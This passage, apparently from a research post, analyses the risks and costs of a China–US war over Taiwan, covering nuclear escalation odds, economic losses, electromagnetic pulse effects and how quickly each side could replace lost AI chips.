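The 37 per cent chance of an invasion comes from a forecasting community, and the other two inputs are McGuire's own estimates. Reasonable changes to these inputs alter the result considerably. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 62 per cent chance of American intervention, which would raise the result to 1.1 per cent. McGuire's own estimate of the chance of an invasion is 25 per cent, which would lower the result to 0.6 per cent.

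McGuire calls his 5 per cent a guess, but he gives reasons for it. Nuclear powers have lost wars or suffered serious defeats without using nuclear weapons, including the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war over Kargil conventional. But either side could mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one, and a few wars have grown far beyond what anyone expected.

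For comparison, the post cites a 2021 estimate by Martin Hellman of 6.7 per cent for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The forecasting group Sentinel gave about 1 per cent for a conflict between India and Pakistan. McGuire also derives rough base rates of 1 in 40 for conflicts involving a nuclear power and 1 in 10 for cases where leaders considered using nuclear weapons. Both base rates depend on a single event, the bombing of Japan in 1945, when no other country could retaliate.

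McGuire expects the danger to fall after the first day or week, once both sides have learned each other's limits. But in the CSIS–MIT games it rose, because China's position became desperate only after several weeks. If a real war followed the same pattern, a first week without nuclear escalation would be little reassurance, and 5 per cent may be too low an estimate for a failing invasion.

It is also too low as an estimate of *any* nuclear use, because McGuire has in mind a war that uses a large part of both arsenals. An electromagnetic pulse over the Pacific or a few warheads on Taiwan would not count. If one in three wars with some nuclear use became a general nuclear war (an invented figure), a 5 per cent chance of general nuclear war would imply a 15 per cent chance of some nuclear use. The full calculation would then give 37% × 50% × 15%, or about 2.8 per cent over ten years. A range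 of 5 to 20 per cent for any nuclear use in a war between the two countries seems defensible. The chance would probably be lower in a war over a blockade, because China would have no stranded army to rescue.

Even McGuire's 0.9 per cent would be a large share of the world's nuclear risk. In a survey the post cites, forecasters with strong records put the chance that nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent, and specialists put it at 8 per cent. An invasion of Taiwan would account for 12 to 23 per cent of that risk. This assumes that any nuclear war between the two countries would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is doubtful.

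The post adds 0.6 percentage points for AI and engineered diseases. It assumes that cooperation between China and the United States could remove about a fifth of those risks, and that an invasion would cut the prospects for such cooperation by a third. With this addition, an invasion would account for about 8 per cent of the total man-made catastrophic risk that specialists expect this century, or 17 per cent of the lower total that the forecasters expect. The addition is even more speculative than the nuclear estimate, because it depends on how much the two governments would have cooperated without a war.

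## What the war would cost each side

A year-long blockade of Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by about 9 per cent and America's by about 3 per cent, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). A conventional war between the two countries would reduce China's output by about 11 per cent and America's by about 7 per cent. These are the most detailed recent estimates, though they depend heavily on assumptions about sanctions and chip supplies. In a conventional war, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each lose a larger share of output than China or the United States. The cost of a nuclear war is much harder to estimate, because such a war could mean anything from an attack on ships at sea to the destruction of Chinese and American cities.

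### A blockade

A blockade would disrupt Taiwan's electricity supply first. Taiwan gets 86 per cent of its electricity from gas and coal, mostly imported, and reportedly stores less than two weeks' worth of gas, according to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund study of what a war would do to China.

CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 games about a blockade of Taiwan in 2028, run by the same team as the CSIS–MIT nuclear games. China's actions ranged from coast guard boardings of merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. The games covered 20 weeks, and for each week the organisers worked out which merchant ships would sail for Taiwan, how many would arrive, and how much electricity the island could then generate.

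If a blockade stopped all ships, Taiwan's coal would run out in about the ninth week and its electricity production would fall to 20 per cent of normal, enough only for emergency services. It would still have enough food after 26 weeks. If Taiwan had built up stocks and made other preparations, it would still have 80 per cent of its normal electricity in the eighth week. Chip factories need constant power, so most would probably close during the blockade, though the government could keep a few running by cutting power to other users.

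In one game, China attacked ships at sea while American forces escorted convoys to Taiwan from Japanese waters. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 per cent of normal in the worst week but had recovered by the end. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and China's military losses were comparable. If the United States tried to break a blockade, both navies could therefore lose about as much as they would in an invasion. China could also bomb Taiwan's power grid, which would make even successful convoys much less useful.

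For the rest of the world, the main cost of a blockade would be the loss of Taiwanese chips. In 2022, Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* put the economic activity at risk at well over $2 trillion a year. Its main components add up to about $2.5 trillion:

- $1.6 trillion in revenue for companies that depend on Taiwanese chips
- $565 billion in other trade with Taiwan
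- $270 billion in Chinese trade that could lose its bank financing
- $100 billion in Chinese investment and lending abroad

This total measures lost revenue rather than lost output, though it is often quoted as the cost of a blockade. A phone company's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, so a dollar of lost revenue means less than a dollar of lost output. On the other hand, Rhodium left out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects in industries such as online shopping and transport. It also assumed that an industry getting a third of its chips from TSMC would lose a third of its revenue. The loss could be much greater, because a carmaker can't sell a car that lacks one essential chip.

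The value of trade through the Taiwan Strait is a poor guide to the cost of a war, because ships bound for Shanghai or Busan can sail east of Taiwan for a little extra fuel. Bloomberg Economics puts that trade at $2.45 trillion in 2022, more than a fifth of the world's sea trade. The Chinese ports along the strait handle only about 5 per cent of the country's sea cargo, according to Glaser and colleagues. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares the strait with the Strait of Hormuz, another narrow passage that a war can close, but a tanker in the Persian Gulf has no other way out. Chatham House is probably still right that a Taiwan crisis would do more damage than the recent disruption at Hormuz, because rerouting ships would not restore the supply of Taiwan's chips.

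Bloomberg Economics estimates that world output would fall by 5.3 per cent in a scenario where a complete blockade lasts a year. The scenario includes tariffs of 50 per cent between China and the United States and 25 per cent between China and America's allies. Production of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent.

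Taiwan loses only 12.5 per cent of its output in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the wargames, because an economy with only a fifth of its usual electricity would surely lose far more. The estimates for China and the United States may be too high, because Bloomberg expects a real blockade to end well before a year is up. A three-month blockade would cost less than a year-long one, but perhaps more than a quarter as much, since idle chip plants might need months to resume exports.

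### What a blockade would do to China

Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium argue in the economic chapter of the German Marshall Fund study that China's costs would rise sharply once investors believed war was likely. After Russia invaded Ukraine and American interest rates rose, foreign investors went from putting $51 billion a year into Chinese stocks and bonds to taking out $289 billion. Even a minor conflict over Taiwan could drive out tens of billions of dollars a week during the worst fighting, though Wright and Vest think China's central bank could cope. CSIS's *Scared Strait* also warns that markets might react well before anyone ran short of goods.

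A long blockade would be harder for China to bear now than ten years ago. Its property boom is over, and bank lending no longer grows fast enough to replace lost exports. China therefore depends more on foreign customers, who might look for other suppliers. Wright and Vest conclude that the longer Taiwan and its partners could hold out, the more likely Beijing would be to back down.

But Taiwan might run out of fuel before sanctions worked, because many governments would have to agree on them and they would then take time to have an effect. Sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The Atlantic Council and Rhodium estimate that full sanctions by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, would cost the world economy $3 trillion, Magnier reports in the South China Morning Post. At least $460 billion of G7 assets would be at immediate risk, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan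 crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports*. About 100 million Chinese jobs depend on foreign demand, 45 million of them on demand from the G7. China would have more to lose, but its government could decide alone to accept the losses, while all seven G7 governments would have to agree.

### Ships, aircraft and soldiers

In an invasion, both sides would suffer losses that neither has seen in decades. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham) describes 24 war games of a conventional invasion set in 2026, and China lost most of them. Under the assumptions the organisers thought most likely, China lost about 155 combat aircraft and 138 ships, while the United States lost 270 aircraft and 17 ships, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023).

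The ship counts make the result look more one-sided than it was. According to CSIS's full report (2023), many of the Chinese ships lost were transports and landing craft, whereas the Americans typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. About 90 per cent of the aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground, mostly because Chinese missiles can reach the few American air bases in the region. When the Americans also attacked air bases in mainland China, average Chinese aircraft losses rose from 155 to 327, according to the defence website 19FortyFive.

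Accounts of the same games differ on how many people died. CSIS's full report gives losses of thousands of American and Japanese service members, while its website gives tens of thousands for the United States and its allies. The New York Sun headlined its article *As Many as 10,000 Yanks Could Perish in Battle of Taiwan*. According to the full report, the United States would suffer about half as many casualties in three weeks as it did in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. About 7,000 American service members died in those wars, so if "casualties" means deaths, the figure is about 3,500. The highest figures may include Taiwanese soldiers or the wounded.

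Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers ended the war games as prisoners. Glaser and colleagues assume that a failed invasion would result in losses of about 100,000 Chinese, 50,000 Taiwanese soldiers, 50,000 Taiwanese civilians and 6,000 Americans. They chose these numbers as a common starting point for every chapter of their study, not as a forecast.

CSIS's results depend on Taiwan continuing to fight, the United States joining in quickly, and Japan letting American aircraft use its bases. If any of these assumptions failed, American losses might be smaller, but Taiwan would probably fall. CSIS also assumes, in China's favour, that Chinese forces fight as skilfully as American ones and unload ships as fast as American forces did late in the Second World War, though China has never attempted a landing on that scale.

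Even if China lost, it might rebuild its forces sooner than the United States did, leaving Taiwan safe for only a few years. Joel Wuthnow, who wrote the military chapter of the German Marshall Fund study, thinks China would need two or three years to replace the ships and aircraft it needed for another landing, and could keep up a weaker blockade in the meantime. The New York Sun reports that the United States would need four to five years to replace its aircraft and 20 to 30 years to replace its carriers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the United States could defend Taiwan with submarines and bombers while it waited for new carriers.

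### Lost output in a conventional war

The table gives Bloomberg Economics' estimates of lost output in the first year, as a percentage of each economy. A dash means Bloomberg gives no figure.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5 | 40 |
| South Korea | – | 23 |
| Japan | – | 14.7 |
| China | 8.9 | 11 |
| European Union | – | 10.9 |
| India | – | 8 |
| United States | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| United Kingdom | – | 6.1 |
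| World | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The 40 per cent figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. The other war figures come from a model that adds up three kinds of damage.

The first cost is a shortage of chips. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62 per cent of its capacity to make the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. China then stops exporting its own less advanced chips, which cuts the rest of the world off from another 32 per cent of that capacity. Outside China, production falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and 65 per cent in other industries that use chips. In China, production falls by only 30 per cent because China keeps its own chips.

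The second is lost trade. In the model, the United States and China stop trading completely, American allies and China impose 50 per cent tariffs on each other, and the fighting disrupts ports from Japan to South-East Asia. For each industry, the model counts only the larger of the losses from trade and from the chip shortage, because a factory that can't get chips would have nothing to sell to the customers it lost.

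The third is a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In South Korea, all three would add to the loss. Chips account for 15.5 percentage points of it, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

Bloomberg thinks the cost to the United States could be higher, because the model leaves out two effects. China supplies many of the critical minerals and magnets that American industry needs, and would probably stop exporting them at once. American share prices and investment also depend heavily on optimism about AI, which the loss of TSMC might end. The model also excludes attacks on either country's homeland and any use of nuclear weapons. The cost could instead be lower, because stockpiles of chips could reduce the damage, and because Bloomberg calculates the costs for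 a year although it expects the fighting to last a few months.

Earlier studies put China's loss higher. Bloomberg's 2024 edition estimated it at 16.7 per cent, according to USIP's *Costly Conflict*. That edition assumed that American allies would join in severe sanctions, as The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* explains. In the 2026 edition, the allies only impose tariffs. This may explain part of the drop, and China's growing chip industry more of it.

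*War with China*, a 2016 RAND study by David Gompert, Astrid Cevallos and Cristina Garafola, gives the highest well-known estimate. It estimates that a severe war lasting a year could cost China 25 to 35 per cent of its output and the United States 5 to 10 per cent, mainly because the fighting would close the seas through which China trades. RAND also advised the United States to prepare for an interruption in critical products from China. That advice is still sound, but China's economy has changed so much since 2016 that the figures are only a rough upper guide.

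### Why China loses a larger share

In all these studies, China loses a larger share of its output than America does, mainly because China depends more on trade and would be fighting beside its own ports. Exports are about 20 per cent of China's economy, compared with 10 per cent of America's, and about 13 per cent of Chinese jobs depend on them. Most of China's imported food, fuel and minerals arrives by sea. The United States could still trade across the Atlantic and with Canada and Mexico, while China would face tariffs or sanctions from most of its richest customers.

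China also has $3.1 trillion in assets abroad that other governments could freeze or seize. Wright and Vest expect American sanctions on China's banks in a major war, probably including its central bank, which would make it harder for China to import energy. They think the world economy would split into an American bloc short of manufactured goods, a Chinese bloc with more goods than it could sell, and a third group that tried to trade with both. The damage to China would depend heavily on how well the United States could enforce an embargo on the third group.

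In dollars, though, the two losses are about equal. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year and the Chinese economy $19 trillion, so Bloomberg's percentages come to about $2 trillion each. The remaining $6.5 trillion or so of the world's $10.6 trillion loss would fall on other countries, most of which would not be fighting.

The gap between China's loss and America's also narrows as the conflict grows. Bloomberg estimates that, as a share of output, China would lose almost three times as much as America in a blockade but less than twice as much in a war. Compared with a blockade, a war would roughly double America's loss but raise China's by only about a quarter, partly because China would then keep its older chips for its own factories. If China could also produce more advanced chips by the time of the war, the gap would probably narrow further.

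Lost output is an imperfect measure of how much either country could still spend on AI. A crash in the share prices of TSMC's ten largest customers, together worth $14 trillion when Bloomberg made its estimates, could stop private AI investment in the United States even if the wider economy shrank by only 7 per cent. China's government can direct state banks to lend to chip plants and data centres during a slump, although it already runs a deficit of nearly 9 per cent of output. The American government could also pay for data centres if Congress passed new laws, which seems likely in a war with China but might take months.

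### Nuclear weapons on Taiwan or at sea

No published model estimates the economic effects of nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, as Bloomberg's does for a blockade. The physical effects of the explosions are fairly well known, but most of what follows about data centres, chip plants and skilled workers is inference.

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons and flattened most buildings within about 1.6 kilometres. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield:

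radius ≈ 1.6 km × (yield in kilotons / 15)^(1/3)

A 10-kiloton weapon would do similar damage out to about 1.4 kilometres, and a 300-kiloton weapon out to about 4.3 kilometres, though fire and radiation can kill people further away. A country could therefore use several low-yield weapons against troops in Taiwan without directly destroying most of the island's industry. The strikes could still kill very large numbers of civilians, as they did in the CSIS–MIT nuclear games.

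Taiwan's chip plants would probably shut down. Their machines align patterns to within a few nanometres, so even moderate shaking could damage them, and a local power failure would spoil wafers that had already spent weeks in production. Nuclear explosions close to the ground would also spread fallout. Many engineers would try to leave the island with their families, and foreign companies would be unlikely to send replacements.

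A nuclear attack on ships far out at sea could kill thousands of sailors but would do almost no direct damage to either country's power grid, data centres or chip plants. The economic harm would come from panic. Investors would expect worse to follow, shipping companies would avoid the region, and people might start to leave large cities. Nobody can reliably estimate how much this would cost.

### An electromagnetic pulse

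A nuclear explosion high above the United States could do more harm to American AI than a dozen explosions on Taiwan, because it could cut the power to data centres across a large region. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* explains that the explosion's electromagnetic pulse does the most damage through long power lines and cables, which collect its energy and carry it into transformers and other equipment.

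The damage would be patchy and hard to predict. The pulse could destroy one device and spare an identical one a few metres away because the two stood at different angles. Some equipment would be permanently damaged, and some would work again after a restart. Governments last tested such weapons in the early 1960s.

An attacker also has to choose between a strong pulse and a wide one. The most damaging part of the pulse is strongest when the weapon explodes about 75 kilometres up, and from that height it could reach about 980 kilometres. To reach all of the continental United States, the weapon would have to explode about 400 kilometres up, and the pulse would be much weaker. A 1962 American test at about that height put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but did not black out the islands.

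Accelerators inside metal racks would probably survive better than the grid that powers them. A data centre also needs cooling and a working network, and its backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most before they need deliveries. If the pulse destroyed many large transformers, the affected region could be without full power for months or longer, since manufacturers normally take a year or more to deliver new ones. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2008 that many people might eventually die for lack of basic necessities. Congress has since adopted some of its recommendations for protecting the grid, but nobody can be sure how well they would work.

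A nuclear explosion at a higher altitude would also damage satellites. It could irradiate up to a fifth of those in low orbit at once, and electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field could keep damaging others for years. A satellite built to last two years might last only a couple of months. The United States relies on satellites more than any other country. Chinese military researchers have studied the effects of such a weapon on networks like Starlink, an American satellite internet system.

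An electromagnetic pulse over eastern China would threaten Chinese data centres and chip plants in the same way. The likely damage to each country therefore depends mostly on whose territory the pulse covers and whether the other side retaliates with its own.

### Strikes on a few cities

Nuclear attacks on a few cities would kill millions of people, and the damage to AI would depend on which cities were hit. Destroying San Francisco or Beijing would kill many of the leading researchers who know how to build advanced models, but it would leave most of the data centres standing because they are elsewhere. The largest group of American data centres is in northern Virginia, about 45 kilometres from the centre of Washington, so it would probably survive the blast of a single weapon on the capital. It might still lose power or staff, and fallout could make it unsafe to enter if the wind blew that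 way.

Very few warheads could do a lot of damage to a country's chip industry. TSMC and Intel both make advanced chips around Phoenix, Arizona, and SMIC has important plants in Shanghai and Beijing. Data centres are less exposed to a small attack because they are more numerous and more spread out than chip plants, especially in the United States.

Each country would still have most of its people and factories after losing three or four of its hundreds of cities, as Japan did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan's war ended within days of the second bomb, but a government that expected further attacks would probably evacuate other cities, reserve fuel and electricity for hospitals and the armed forces, and close most data centres that had no military use. AI development could stop almost completely for months even where the equipment was undamaged.

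### General nuclear war

A general nuclear war would probably end large-scale AI development in both countries for many years. In the three CSIS–MIT war games that ended in general nuclear war, hundreds of millions of people died. Power stations, ports, refineries and chip plants would be likely targets or close to them. A few surviving data centres might have power, but they would have few engineers and no new chips, and would be a low priority for scarce electricity.

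The United States would have more warheads left to fire, so more might explode in China. China also has large cities that would burn easily, and it imports much of its food. These are reasons to expect China to come out worse off than the United States, but 200 warheads would be enough to destroy either country's modern economy. Knowing which country lost more people or cities would be little help in predicting which could build advanced AI ten years later.

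Scientists disagree about how much harm a nuclear war would do through its effects on the climate. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are intense enough, the soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and it can block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The toll from a war between the United States and China might fall between these estimates, because China has far fewer warheads than Russia.

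In 2018, however, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cool the world much. Robock and others replied that the simulated area resembled an American suburb, with far less to burn than a dense Asian city. Estimates of famine also depend on whether countries keep trading food and how quickly farmers change crops. The most pessimistic figures are for a halt in trade, which seems likely after a general nuclear war but less so after a small one.

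There is least disagreement about the largest wars. If both countries burned dozens of cities, even moderate cooling would reduce food supplies when ports, fertiliser plants and fuel supplies had already been destroyed. A global famine seems unlikely after a handful of nuclear explosions, though cooling of a fraction of a degree could still damage some harvests.

### Relative damage by level of war

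The percentages are Bloomberg Economics' estimates of output lost in the first year.

| Level | China | United States | Taiwan and American allies | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 8.9%, with more if sanctions are severe | 3.2%, with heavy naval losses if it breaks the blockade | Taiwan 12.5%, probably much more without fuel | Fairly firm that China loses a larger share than the United States; the sizes depend on how long it lasts |
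| Conventional invasion | 11% (16.7% in the 2024 edition); most of its landing fleet | 6.6%; about 270 aircraft and 17 ships | Taiwan 40%, South Korea 23%, Japan 14.7% | Moderate for the order, weak for exact figures; military losses come from games |
| Nuclear use on Taiwan or at sea | Little direct damage at home | Little direct damage at home, possibly thousands of military deaths | Catastrophic for Taiwan if the weapons explode there | Firm on blast, weak on panic and trade |
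| Electromagnetic pulse over one homeland | Severe if over China | Severe if over the United States, with months of lost computing possible | Little direct damage, except to satellites | Weak, because few tests exist |
| A few cities on each side | Millions dead, AI work mostly stopped for months | The same | Severe if American bases in Japan or South Korea are also targets | Firm on deaths, mostly inference on AI |
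| General nuclear war | Ruined as a modern economy, perhaps with more deaths | Ruined as a modern economy | Severe everywhere, with a possible famine | Firm that both are ruined, weak on who suffers more and on climate |

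## How fast each side could replace lost chips

If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, American companies could probably get some new accelerators from plants in Arizona within a year or two, but regaining their pre-war supply would take much longer. China would lose less because it buys less from Taiwan, but its own plants make far fewer accelerators, and weaker ones. The United States would probably stay ahead in compute for the first few years, unless it lost many of its data centres or the electricity to run them. After that, the lead would depend on which country's chip production grew faster.

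### Damage to TSMC's plants

An uncontested blockade would do the least damage, because TSMC could probably shut its fabs down in an orderly way. Even short interruptions can ruin many wafers, though. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) lists a 2021 power cut in which TSMC lost 30,000 to 40,000 wafers at one of its older plants, and a winter storm the same year in which Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers in Texas. Samsung took more than a month to return its plant to normal, although its staff were safe and its suppliers could reach it. After a long blockade, all of Taiwan's fabs would be trying to restart at once and competing for the same engineers and spare parts. It seems reasonable to guess that the first plants would take a few months and the last a year.

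An invasion could destroy the plants. They stand on Taiwan's west coast, less than 100 miles from the mainland, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), and Stratechery notes that Chinese missiles could easily destroy them without an invasion. A researcher in Tom's Hardware warned that one well-placed missile on Hsinchu, where TSMC has six major fabs, could mean no new iPhones for three years. That probably overstates the effect of a single missile, because TSMC also has large advanced fabs in Tainan and Taichung. But a fab could stop working without a direct hit, because the plants in a science park share power lines, water and gas supplies.

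Even undamaged plants might sit idle for lack of demand. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that a war can destroy demand for the goods that contain chips, and with it the investment that keeps production going. Demand for AI chips would probably survive, since governments at war would want them, but TSMC also relies on phone and computer makers to pay for its fabs.

In a tabletop exercise reported by DigiTimes, participants proposed making more key materials in Taiwan, protecting staff and equipment so that fabs could resume work after a conflict, and flying chips out to customers during one. Air freight suits chips because they are small and valuable, but it would need airspace that China did not control.

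### Why capture would probably not restart production

Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). With so many steps, even a small error rate at each one can ruin most of the chips. If each of 1,000 steps independently ruins one chip in 1,000, the yield (the share of chips that work at the end) is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If each step ruins only one chip in 10,000, the yield is 90 per cent. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from keeping these errors rare, which takes constant adjustment by its own engineers and those of its suppliers.

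An occupying power would therefore need foreign specialists as well as foreign supplies. In ChinaTalk's 2022 interview *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association says that ASML keeps teams of engineers next to TSMC's fabs, and he doubts that ASML would keep sending them after an invasion. He concludes that China can destroy or spare Taiwan's chipmaking ability but cannot take it over.

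TSMC's plants might not run after a Chinese seizure, though some people assume they would. A prominent Chinese economist said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to Defense Priorities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out an AI race. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and its forces took over TSMC's plants. This set American companies back a long way, and in some games China also gained compute by restarting production. The games show that people who think about AI find a seizure tempting, but a restart in a game is not evidence that the real machines would run.

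China might still find useful things in captured plants, including finished chips, spare parts for machines it already owns, and documents that would save its engineers years of trial and error. Some of TSMC's older production lines use equipment that Chinese technicians know how to maintain. These gains would mostly help China's own fabs, and none would give it TSMC's current output.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

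In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, a US Army journal, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Tom's Hardware reports that Chen Ming-tong, the director of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, thought this unnecessary because China could not run the plants even if it captured them.

The threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs would deter an invasion only if China wanted them working, believed that Taiwan would destroy them, and cared more about losing them than about gaining the island. None of these seems likely. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would wreck the core of its own economy, and expect Beijing to use the destruction as propaganda. Destroying the fabs could also give the United States less reason to mount a counter-offensive. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an American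 policy of destroying TSMC would make Taiwanese people trust Washington less and weaken their will to resist.

Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage more believable. Engineers could spoil the photomasks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, or contaminate the mirrors inside the lithography machines. Sabotage would be hard to time, because acting in the first week would cripple an industry that Taiwan might still keep, and by the last week Chinese soldiers might already control the buildings. Individual engineers could also decide for themselves whether to do it, whatever the government had ordered.

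Taiwan could instead evacuate the people who know most about production. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to move during a war, so the government would have to pick a small group in advance and send them to Japan or South Korea. Yadav and Reason consider this unlikely, and worry that some of the engineers would never return. But evacuation would help the United States in the AI race much more than demolition or sabotage would. All three would deny production to China, but evacuated engineers could also help run fabs in Arizona.

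### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking differ mostly because they count different things. MUFG estimates that Taiwan accounts for over 20 per cent of all chip manufacturing, over 60 per cent of chips made with processes below 10 nanometres, and over 90 per cent of the most sophisticated chips. The nanometre labels are names for generations of technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations says Taiwanese companies have 68 per cent of the market, which must mean the market for contract chipmaking.

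Fortune (2023) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 92 per cent. Defense Priorities used the same figure in 2022, taking it from an industry study published in 2021, before TSMC made any advanced chips in Arizona. The figure also covers all of TSMC's production, wherever it takes place, so as Arizona's output grows, TSMC could keep 90 per cent of the market while Taiwan's share falls.

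The United States is weaker in packaging than in fabrication. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that the country had 12 per cent of the world's chip fabrication but less than 2 per cent of its assembly, testing and packaging. About 85 per cent of the chips that American companies sold went through packaging plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia. These figures cover ordinary chips as well as accelerators. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected that China and Taiwan would keep the largest share of assembly, testing and packaging, although leading companies were starting to build advanced packaging plants near new American and European fabs.

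Taiwan's foreign minister says Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's AI servers, but that figure probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico and elsewhere. Continuum Economics, a forecasting firm, cites official trade data showing that 45 per cent of America's advanced chips come directly from Taiwan. America's dependence is higher than that because many Taiwanese chips arrive inside servers from other countries.

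### Plants outside Taiwan

The table lists the main plants that could help replace Taiwanese production and the schedules companies had announced by early 2026. Chip plants often open late, so the later dates are less reliable.

| Plant | Product | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre chips | late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | 2027 |
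| TSMC, Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre chips | by 2030 |
| TSMC, Arizona, packaging | advanced packaging | 2029 |
| Amkor, Arizona | advanced packaging | 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona | its most advanced chips, roughly 2-nanometre class | 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio | advanced chips | 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2-nanometre chips | 2026 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | older types of chip | late 2024 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2-nanometre chips | 2027 |
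| Micron, Idaho | memory | 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | packaging of high-bandwidth memory | 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab could do more for AI than its size suggests. Press reports in 2025 put its capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. A wafer has room for about 60 of the very large dies that Nvidia uses, of which perhaps 40 would work, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators needs two. If the fab made nothing else, it could supply processors for

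240,000 × 40 / 2 = 4.8 million accelerators a year

That is probably comparable to Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2025, so *Superintelligence Strategy* goes too far in claiming that an invasion would remove the West's access to new AI chips. Apple and other customers would have to give up their capacity at the fab, but the American government could order them to do so in a war. The chips would also be a generation or more behind, because Nvidia designed its newer Rubin accelerators for a 3-nanometre process.

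But processors are only one part of an accelerator. With eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in each, the number of finished accelerators is the smallest of

- processor sets,
- places on advanced packaging lines, and
- memory stacks divided by eight.

Packaging would probably be the tightest limit until about 2028, since TSMC still sends its Arizona chips to Taiwan to be packaged. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Amkor and Samsung do some in South Korea, but these plants are much smaller than those in Taiwan. Their methods also differ from TSMC's, so Nvidia would have to adapt and test its designs, which might take a year.

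If the war reached South Korea, memory would become the limit on AI chip production. SK Hynix and Samsung supplied about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, mostly from Korean plants. Nvidia would need about 38 million stacks of it to finish 4.8 million accelerators. SK Hynix could manage without TSMC's dies by going back to an older type of memory, but the Korean plants are exposed to Chinese missiles and run on imported fuel. Micron could not fill the gap quickly because it makes its memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Tom's Hardware describes one analyst's scenario in which China destroys TSMC and the war also knocks out South Korea's chipmakers. In that scenario, China becomes the world's main supplier of electronics, with technology 15 to 20 years behind today's. This is one of the worst non-nuclear outcomes for the United States.

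Intel and Samsung could take over some of TSMC's work, but each company's process has its own design rules, so engineers would need a year or two to redo the layout of a large chip and get it working. Intel has also made few advanced chips for other companies. Japan's new plants would help less, because Kumamoto makes older chips and Rapidus has never produced in volume.

Even without a war, American chipmaking capacity should grow by 203 per cent by 2032, according to a projection reported by Vision of Humanity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that TSMC's overseas fabs are already producing in high volume, and compares Arizona's suppliers with the dense cluster around Hsinchu. Several Taiwanese materials companies are also setting up in Arizona, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors*. But the council thinks replacing Taiwan-made chips would be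 nearly impossible, even over several years.

### China's chip industry

SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips since about 2022 without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. Its older machines have to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of Huawei's most advanced AI chips worked, up from 20 per cent a year before. The yield had improved quickly but was still poor by TSMC's standards.

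Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each 910C has about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell, so 600,000 would match about 200,000 Blackwells.

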